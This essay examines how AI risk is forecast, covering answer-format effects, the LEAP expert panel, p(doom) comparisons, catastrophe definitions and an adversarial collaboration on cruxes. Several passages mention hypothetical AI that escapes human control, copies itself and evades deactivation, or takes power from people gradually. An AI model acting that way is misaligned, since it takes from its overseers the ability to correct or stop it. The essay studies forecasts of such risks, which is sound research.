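The respondents don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists, and many would be hard to place in either of Newton's two camps. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely good.

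### 5%, or 1 in 15 million

The most extreme effect of an answer format comes from a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked college graduates how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events, such as a lightning strike, as examples.

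A 5% chance of extinction is 750,000 times as high as a 1 in 15 million chance. In a world of eight billion people, the first means 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. A government might reorganise its whole budget around the danger if it believed the first figure, but might reasonably spend the money on road safety if it believed the second. Grace and colleagues report that the study also found a gap of nearly six powers of ten when the question was about AI.

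Probably neither figure accurately reflects what people believed. On a percentage scale, 5% looks small, and someone who thinks "almost certainly not" may write it down without considering anything smaller. But a list of very rare events suggests that the answer belongs among them. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

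AI researchers work with numbers, which may protect them from such large swings. Grace and colleagues add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, so a little more reflection is unlikely to bring their answers down to one in millions. This correlation is limited evidence, though, since people may think more about a risk because they consider it high. AI Impacts could measure how much the format affects researchers' answers by giving a random half of its next sample the "1 in X" format.

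Bundled claims don't explain any of this, because the college graduates had trouble expressing their belief as a number even with only one event and one deadline to consider. Separating a claim into parts wouldn't help them and might make things worse, since they would have to estimate several tiny probabilities, and multiplying those together would compound the errors.

A better answer format doesn't help when a question bundles several claims together. Even if every researcher in ESPAI had given a perfectly calibrated answer about "future AI advances", nobody could tell from the answers how much of the danger came from misuse and how much from misalignment. The same problem affects a question on which 86% said that the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that people might have meant that it was very likely, very harmful,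 or both.

### Slow, moderate or rapid

A dispute in late 2025 involved both problems. The Forecasting Research Institute had started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey in which experts make predictions about AI, including some that depend on a stated condition. One question described three versions of the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI.

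Each description contained many separate predictions. In the slow version, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and plan and book a family holiday. Robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. Cars couldn't yet drive themselves everywhere, and scientific breakthroughs still came almost entirely from people. In the rapid version, AI wrote novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompeted every human programmer and developed new cures for cancer by itself.

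Real progress doesn't have to match any one of these scenarios across every capability. By late 2026, AI had already gone beyond the slow scenario in mathematics. But at the end of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected household robots of roughly the kind needed for the dishwasher task in mid-2032, too late even for the slow scenario. If both trends hold until 2030, a panellist will have to decide how to weigh the progress in mathematics against the lag in household robotics.

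Critics complained that the "slow" option described progress that was far too fast, and they were right that no option had AI staying roughly as it was in 2025. One critic exaggerated in calling the slow option nearly AGI, or AGI outright, since in its description AI produces mediocre writing and assists people more often than it replaces them. One proposed defining slow progress as AI staying roughly at its 2025 level, and asking separately how good AI already was.

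One LEAP report author replied that panellists had to choose the version "best matching" reality, so someone who expected less progress than the slow version described could choose it without contradiction. The instructions also acknowledged that progress might be slow in some respects and fast in others, and asked for an overall judgement. More options would have meant more reading, and tired respondents give worse answers. The author added that the team had tried a version with a section on current abilities, and that the question was one of many and wasn't meant to measure extreme possibilities.

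Replacing one bundled question with ten separate ones could tire respondents, which is a fair concern. Asking for the "best matching" scenario also makes the question answerable, but it makes the answer less informative, because a person who chooses "slow" may expect coffee-making robots or no progress at all. Some respondents thought that AI in 2025 had already reached the slow scenario, while critics thought reaching it by 2030 would be remarkable. People who disagree this much about current AI could still give the same forecast.

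### A vote is not a probability

The other complaint was that the institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. It had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each version at the end of 2030, not how likely each version was. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

A predicted share of the vote can be very different from a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may give her a 90% chance of winning. In a survey about AI progress, one panellist might be certain that progress will be uneven and that the panel will disagree about it, with 23% voting "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody votes "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect "rapid" to get 23% of the vote on average, but only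 the second thinks it could win a majority.

The two numbers are equal if voters are unanimous in every possible future, as they are in the second panellist's forecast. Unanimity is least likely for descriptions like these, which contain so many predictions that reasonable people will weigh them differently. Bundling the predictions together therefore made the arithmetical mistake worse.

The author at first defended the use of probabilities. Asking about votes made sense because "rapid progress" has no official measure, and a later vote gives the institute something to score predictions against. Earlier research had used the same technique, which relies on the combined judgement of a crowd. This justifies the question but doesn't make the answer a probability.

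By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It also corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid version. The blogger titotal, who seems to have helped persuade the institute, published a full account of the error. The 23% figure is a prediction about a future survey of experts, so it doesn't measure how likely rapid progress is.

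### Lists of p(doom)

Everyone in a survey group at least answers identically worded questions. Collections of p(doom) figures usually lack that advantage, because each expert has answered a different question, often one they chose themselves.

A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared the survey with earlier estimates of the risk and found its results about the fourth highest of roughly fifteen. The others included estimates by Christiano, by Garfinkel and from one of Grace's surveys. The commenter noted that Christiano's estimate covered only one type of alignment failure, and that the AI researcher Rohin Shah's covered only AI that works against people as an adversary, so each is a minimum for its author's estimate of the total risk. Including the missing kinds of catastrophe could have raised both estimates, and the survey might then have ranked lower.

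The next table shows five estimates of the kind found in such lists. The columns to the right of each estimate give information that the lists usually omit.

| Whose estimate | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | 5%, later over 10% | Misaligned AI takes power from humanity for good | 2070 | None |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | None |
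| Alexander | 20% | The first AIs able to eliminate humanity want to | None | AI passes the point of no return |
| Median researcher in ESPAI, 2023 | 10% | Extinction or disempowerment because people can't control AI | None | None |
| Median researcher in ESPAI, 2023 | 5% | Something extremely bad | None | AI that can do every task exists |

Without those columns, a reader could wrongly conclude that Carlsmith and Hubinger agree. Carlsmith's higher figure, from 2022, covered about 48 years, while Hubinger's covers ten. If both estimates were exactly 10% and the risk were spread evenly over each period, Carlsmith's would be about 0.2% a year and Hubinger's about 1%. Hubinger's estimate is also for a narrower outcome, since people could permanently lose power and still be alive.

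The list also doesn't show that Alexander is twice as worried as Hubinger, because Hubinger's estimate has a deadline and doesn't assume that the point of no return is reached.

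## What do forecasters say when asked about one claim at a time?

Nobody can make a list of p(doom) figures comparable afterwards, because we don't know how Hubinger would have answered Carlsmith's question. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking everyone in LEAP the same questions, most of them with dates and definitions. The panel's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer. Most of the public group are unusually engaged participants from earlier research, and the institute weights the group's answers to match the American population.

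The institute surveys the panel in monthly "waves", each on a different subject, and usually reports the median expert's answer. Different experts can be in the middle on different questions, so a set of medians may not match any one person's view of the future.

### How soon will AI be very powerful?

The wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 included a question that defined AGI in unusual detail. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A footnote to the article gives a stricter standard, which requires outperforming the *top* human on the vast majority of such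 tasks.

Panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with 2047 as the median year.

The institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that date assumes AGI arrives this century, which forecasters gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI is therefore 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and 20% by 2039. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. That is about seven years later than the headline date, though these figures are only approximate because they are products of medians.

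The panel's short-range forecasts can already be compared with results. One question used a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of software task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time instead of half. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the wave opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the wave opened and while panellists were still answering, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase was most of the growth that the panel expected by the end of the year.

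The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR's 50% horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate, going from three hours to eight takes five months. At half that rate it would take ten months, and AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

These forecasts cover only METR's measure, which depends partly on METR's methods. ErnestScribbler calculates that taking account of failed attempts by the people who timed the tasks would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. That would put the Mythos preview at 4.0 to 4.6 hours, well past the experts' forecast for December, without any change in the model. The measure is also weak evidence about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from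 benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A panellist could therefore greatly underestimate progress on the benchmark and still be roughly right about progress in office work.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's paper on the first waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year, and it happened within the first year. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one that year. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do happen, but it looks worse because nearly all the other misses were in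 the same direction.

### Acceleration, measured indirectly

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey wave on AI research, hoping to get forecasts of the mechanism of recursive self-improvement. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results.

One question was about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, because an AI that can improve AI needs to program well. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was still far too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages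 make it look.

The other questions were less directly about the mechanism. The median expert expected AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. The median expert also expected beginners to still make up only about 7% or 8% of new staff at the largest technology companies in 2040, compared with 15% in 2019, and the world's biggest data centres to have 2.6 times their 2024 capacity by 2030.

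A company's value per employee can rise because AI does more of the work or because investors are irrationally optimistic, and panellists offered both explanations. Companies may also hire fewer beginners because they use more contractors. These trends could continue for a decade without any feedback loop. METR's study inside Anthropic, which estimated that progress had doubled in speed, came much closer to measuring such a loop. So did METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, which relied heavily on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task in AI development.

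None of these questions measures takeoff speed. The institute could ask about it directly, as AI Impacts did in 2023, and repeat the question every year to see whether the answers change in response to events.

### As big as electricity

The panel has also answered a deliberately broad question about AI's overall importance in 2040. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

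In spring 2026, experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. The superforecasters' figures were nearly the same. Among people who had also answered in summer 2025, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Over nine months of the same news, most panellists changed their forecasts little, but 15% raised theirs by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

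Levels 9 and 10 together have a 35% chance, but the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Although this comparison mixes averages with medians, it suggests that many experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

The scale measures how much AI changes society, so a catastrophe would score as highly as a golden age. The institute asked separately whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a positive effect. People who thought AI would help in one way often thought it would hurt in another. Among experts, 72.7% expected it to make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

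### The same two futures, for better and worse

For its next two waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast what would follow if, in 2030, AI was assisting human workers (its slow scenario) or at least matching the best of them (its rapid scenario). The table shows the median expert's answers. The health forecasts come from *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, published in August, and the rest come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

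| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

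The experts expect rapid AI progress to save over a million lives in 2050 alone, and also to make a catastrophe more likely. These forecasts are compatible, but someone who judged AI by an overall good or bad feeling would struggle to make both.

The forecasts for economic growth are modest. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects the advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with a recent average of about 2%, and sees a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. At 5%, output takes about 14 years to double, while Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires it to double in four. Most of the experts expected nothing like a takeoff in growth, even though the scenario had AI matching the best humans twenty years earlier. Poorer countries would gain less, partly because AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich ones. The panel also expected life satisfaction to rise only slightly.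 On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were 5.5 or 5.6.

One question in the August article is about how useful AI already is. The median expert thought that American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026. Panellists noted that a minority of very heavy users raise this average, so the typical user would probably accept much less.

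### What counts as an AI catastrophe

By the institute's definition, a catastrophe happens if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. At today's population, that is over 800 million people. An AI catastrophe is one that AI causes directly, by any means. A plague that terrorists design with a chatbot counts, and so does a massacre by an AI that has escaped human control. The figures therefore don't isolate misalignment risk. They also leave out part of it, because misaligned AI could take power from people gradually, as in Christiano's account, without killing hundreds of millions.

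Panellists also forecast the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median was 15% if progress was rapid. The median expert attributed two thirds of the total risk to AI if progress was rapid and roughly 30% if it was slow. If the slow scenario's 2% for AI is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. Subtracting AI's part leaves about 5% in both scenarios, so the experts seem to think that rapid progress adds risk from AI and leaves other risks about the same. Some panellists doubted that anyone could make this subtraction, since AI is becoming so entangled with everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

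Forecasters thought far smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%, despite the worry they express in opinion polls. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then about 16%. Panellists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

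Two of the wave's other questions, on authoritarianism and cybercrime losses, are closer to misuse. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the ten largest economies besides China and Russia would be authoritarian by 2040. Panellists who expected this argued that AI strengthens surveillance and censorship. Those who expected high cybercrime losses mostly blamed deception, such as deepfakes and personalised scams.

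The panel also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models. This didn't count, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released the models.

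### Four percent or eight percent

Suppose Ana and Ben both accept the experts' figures for 2100, a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Ana gives rapid progress a 25% chance and Ben gives it 75%. For simplicity, they ignore the moderate scenario and assign the remaining probability to slow progress.

Ana: (25% × 10%) + (75% × 2%) = 2.5% + 1.5% = 4%.

Ben: (75% × 10%) + (25% × 2%) = 7.5% + 0.5% = 8%.

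Ben's p(doom) is twice Ana's only because they disagree about how capable AI will be in 2030, which they should have settled by 2031. They agree about how dangerous each future would be, but someone who saw only their p(doom) figures might have them debate whether AI can be controlled.

Changing his view about timing cannot raise Ben's total above 10%, even if he becomes certain of rapid progress. Anyone whose total is much higher must disagree with the panel about the danger itself or be considering a different disaster.

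### Fifty-nine people who worry more

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, let its organisers publish their forecasts. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

They also expected AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts did. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those jobs include manual work, which LEAP's definition leaves out, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone.

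The survey gives little support to the idea that respondents who worry more do so because they expect AGI sooner. Respondents with earlier dates did tend to see more risk, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the correlation squared). Nearly three quarters of respondents gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2035, yet they still disagreed enormously about how likely disaster was.

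Their 25% and the panel's 10% measure different things. The summit's question covered every cause, and losing power permanently doesn't require mass death. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome. The organisers had also invited people who already took such risks seriously, and a reader complained that most of them came from one school of thought.

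The leaders did distinguish between misalignment and misuse when they considered where the field should put more effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. The group leaned very slightly towards less work on misaligned AI taking over. These answers don't show which risk they considered more likely, since someone may want more work on a smaller risk because hardly anyone is working on it.

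### Dividing the risk by cause

A study by MIT researchers came closer to separating the causes by asking 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, one by one. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. According to the University of Queensland (2026), they answered anonymously over three rounds, which limited how much individual interests could sway the results.

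These figures are far above LEAP's 0.08% and 1% for 2030, mostly because the threshold for a "catastrophe" was much lower. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy was enough. Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks aren't independent, so the true total would be lower, but LEAP's experts gave only about a 16% chance by 2031 to an event for which 50 deaths would be enough. The MIT study may have counted losses that build up slowly, such as those from fraud, as well as single events. Asking about 24 dangers separately may also have raised the answers, since respondents may feel that each danger deserves a few percentage points.

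Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models one of ESPAI's questions about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk also had each model choose the most likely main cause from four options. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the choices, competitive pressure 10%, organisational failures 1%, and malicious use almost none.

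Each model had to pick a single cause, so it would choose loss of control whether that made up all of its 10% or only four points of it, with two points for each of the others. We therefore can't conclude that 88% of the risk comes from loss of control. Kauk could have measured each cause's share by asking the models to divide the 10% among them. The options also overlap, because competition might drive companies to hand control to AI.

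The models' agreement isn't much evidence about the risk, because they learned from much of the same text, including published surveys. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk doesn't treat the answers as independent judgements. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, but price is only a rough guide to ability.

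### Does rapid progress cause the extra risk?

LEAP's experts consider a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. It doesn't follow that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Alexander illustrates this with an election. If the Democrats win in 2026, the economy may well be bad in 2027, but perhaps they won because it was already bad. The forecast would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether voting for Democrats hurts the economy.

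Reckless companies and weak governments might produce both rapid progress and catastrophe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 11% in a careless world and 1% in a careful one, however fast AI improves. Suppose too that 90% of worlds with rapid progress are careless, compared with 10% of those with slow progress. The risk given rapid progress is then (90% × 11%) + (10% × 1%) = 10%, and the risk given slow progress is (10% × 11%) + (90% × 1%) = 2%. These match the panel's figures, even though the speed of progress doesn't affect the risk in this example.

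Speed itself probably adds danger. One reason to think so is that panellists on both sides wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But the forecasts can't show how much of the difference in risk comes from speed. The institute could find out by adding carelessness as another condition and asking for the risk in all four combinations. Human panellists would tire as the conditions multiplied, though AI forecasters wouldn't. However, Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute now plans to test them on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

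Ana and Ben don't need to know any of this to work out their totals, because they are only predicting, but it matters once they want to change how fast AI develops.

The conditions also combine several claims, as the dispute over LEAP's scenarios showed, so a panellist who thinks that robots will lag has to imagine a future they don't expect. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* suggests that people may also have misread the question about these scenarios because it was so long. A narrower condition, such as "AI can do every part of an AI researcher's job by 2030", would be easier to check and would show whether panellists fear AI's research ability in particular.

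### Whose forecasts to trust

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 for decades, so the best evidence of the panellists' judgement comes from questions that resolve sooner. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by Benjamin Todd, a panellist who writes about AI, compares many of these shorter-term forecasts with what happened. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panellists', but by September the score was 94%. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

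Forecasts about AI use were closer. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The panel's worst errors were therefore about what AI can do, at least on tests. Those errors are a reason to raise the chance of rapid progress, perhaps from Ana's 25% towards Ben's 75%. They don't by themselves justify changing the 2% or the 10%, because a panel that is poor at predicting benchmarks could still be good at judging how governments respond to danger.

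The institute hopes to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions such as the programming benchmark and see what they believe about other subjects. But Nardo (2026) warns in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with excellent records on AI's abilities have done much worse on politics and culture. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an old scenario in which Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents but got most of his political predictions wrong. Whether rapid progress ends in catastrophe depends heavily on politics, so a panellist who foresaw the benchmark scores may have no special insight into the 10%.

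## On which claims do experts who disagree about AI risk part ways?

Ana and Ben would agree about AI risk once they learned how capable AI was in 2030. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions whose answers might resolve disagreements about AI risk among 22 real people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an account of it in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

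Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued on a forum and questioned one another on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

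The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left people alive and fairly prosperous would not count.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
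| --- | --- | --- |
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics contributed little even to the concerned group's five-point drop. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited how governments and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Such a small shift in beliefs isn't unusual either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations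 said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Putting a number on a crux

The organisers tested 37 possible cruxes, all but one of them events that might happen by 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

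Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and that catastrophe would then be 28% likely. Her 20% has to be the weighted average of the two cases:

20% = (35% × 28%) + (65% × 15.7%).

Learning the answer would therefore raise her estimate by 8 points or lower it by about 4. The organisers measured such changes on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight than subtraction does to changes between small probabilities, such as from 0.1% to 0.2%. For a change from p to q, the size is

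q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With logarithms to base 10, Alice's rise to 28% has a size of 0.0080 and her fall to 15.7% has a size of 0.0027. Weighting these by 35% and 65% and adding them gives the crux a value of information of 0.0045 for her. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so the crux is about 2% as informative.

A question can be informative for two people without bringing them closer, so the organisers also calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. In their example, two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael put the risk at 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The question is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. If the answer is yes, Blake would say 0.22%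 and Yael 30.5%, widening the gap to 30.3 points, while a no would narrow it to 19.2.

Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The organisers combined these into 22.2%, using an average of the two people's odds. The expected gap is then

(22.2% × 30.3) + (77.8% × 19.2) = 21.7 points,

about one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into 1.2 points.

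The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks "yes" is less likely than Yael does. With Yael's 31.5%, it would stay at 22.7 points. Answering a question can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about the answer. Unlike Ana and Ben, Blake and Yael will be at least 19 points apart whatever the answer is, because they disagree about how dangerous such an AI would be.

### Thirty-seven possible cruxes

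The table shows seven of the events. All the figures are medians, and the last column gives the value for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Expected change in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 5.4% narrower |
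| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 20% / 5% | 25% / 0.20% | 2.8% narrower |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 2.1% narrower |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 1.6% narrower |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 0.1% narrower |
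| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 1.6% wider |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 10.3% wider |

METR's verdict was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting two versions of the question. Most of the expected narrowing of disagreement comes from the case in which METR doesn't find these abilities and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. Some concerned participants would worry less if that happened, because it would show that evaluators could catch the danger in time.

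The last row has the opposite effect. The concerned group would trust the alignment researchers' change of mind, but most sceptics would ignore it. Since both groups expect the researchers not to change their minds, the concerned group will most likely end up slightly more worried and the sceptics unchanged. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people who already think as they do (for the sceptics, other superforecasters) would change their minds.

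The median person in either group would not change their estimate of the risk if economic growth sped up, or if AI wrote successful apps and academic articles by itself. These participants seem to have separated AI's usefulness from its danger, a distinction missing from many of the arguments examined earlier.

OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, so one event in the table has already happened. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had. By the groups' own forecasts, it should barely change the median sceptic's estimate of the risk and lower the median concerned participant's by a few points.

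These small percentages don't prove that the groups would still disagree after seven more years of evidence, because the organisers asked about one event at a time and several surprises together might move people much further. Adding the percentages wouldn't give the combined effect, because the events are related. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% also can't consistently expect to change much, since a greater than 10% chance of ending up at 1% or more would already put the estimate above 0.1%.

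The forecasts were also unstable. Participants had about ten minutes for most of the questions. In one quick forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size. When the organisers asked again and allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disasters.

### Closer over a thousand years

The two groups agreed almost exactly on how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, a claim that people often take to be the main dispute. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

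The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still require people, and that AI would take longer to acquire physical skills than mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Much of the 405-year difference therefore comes from disagreement about takeoff and diffusion.

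The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, the set included the loss of half the human population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
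| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' rows add up to more than their total because each figure is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree largely about timing, but broadening the definition narrowed much of the gap between their forecasts even without a longer horizon. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics', whereas for the broader set of outcomes by the same date it was less than five times as high.

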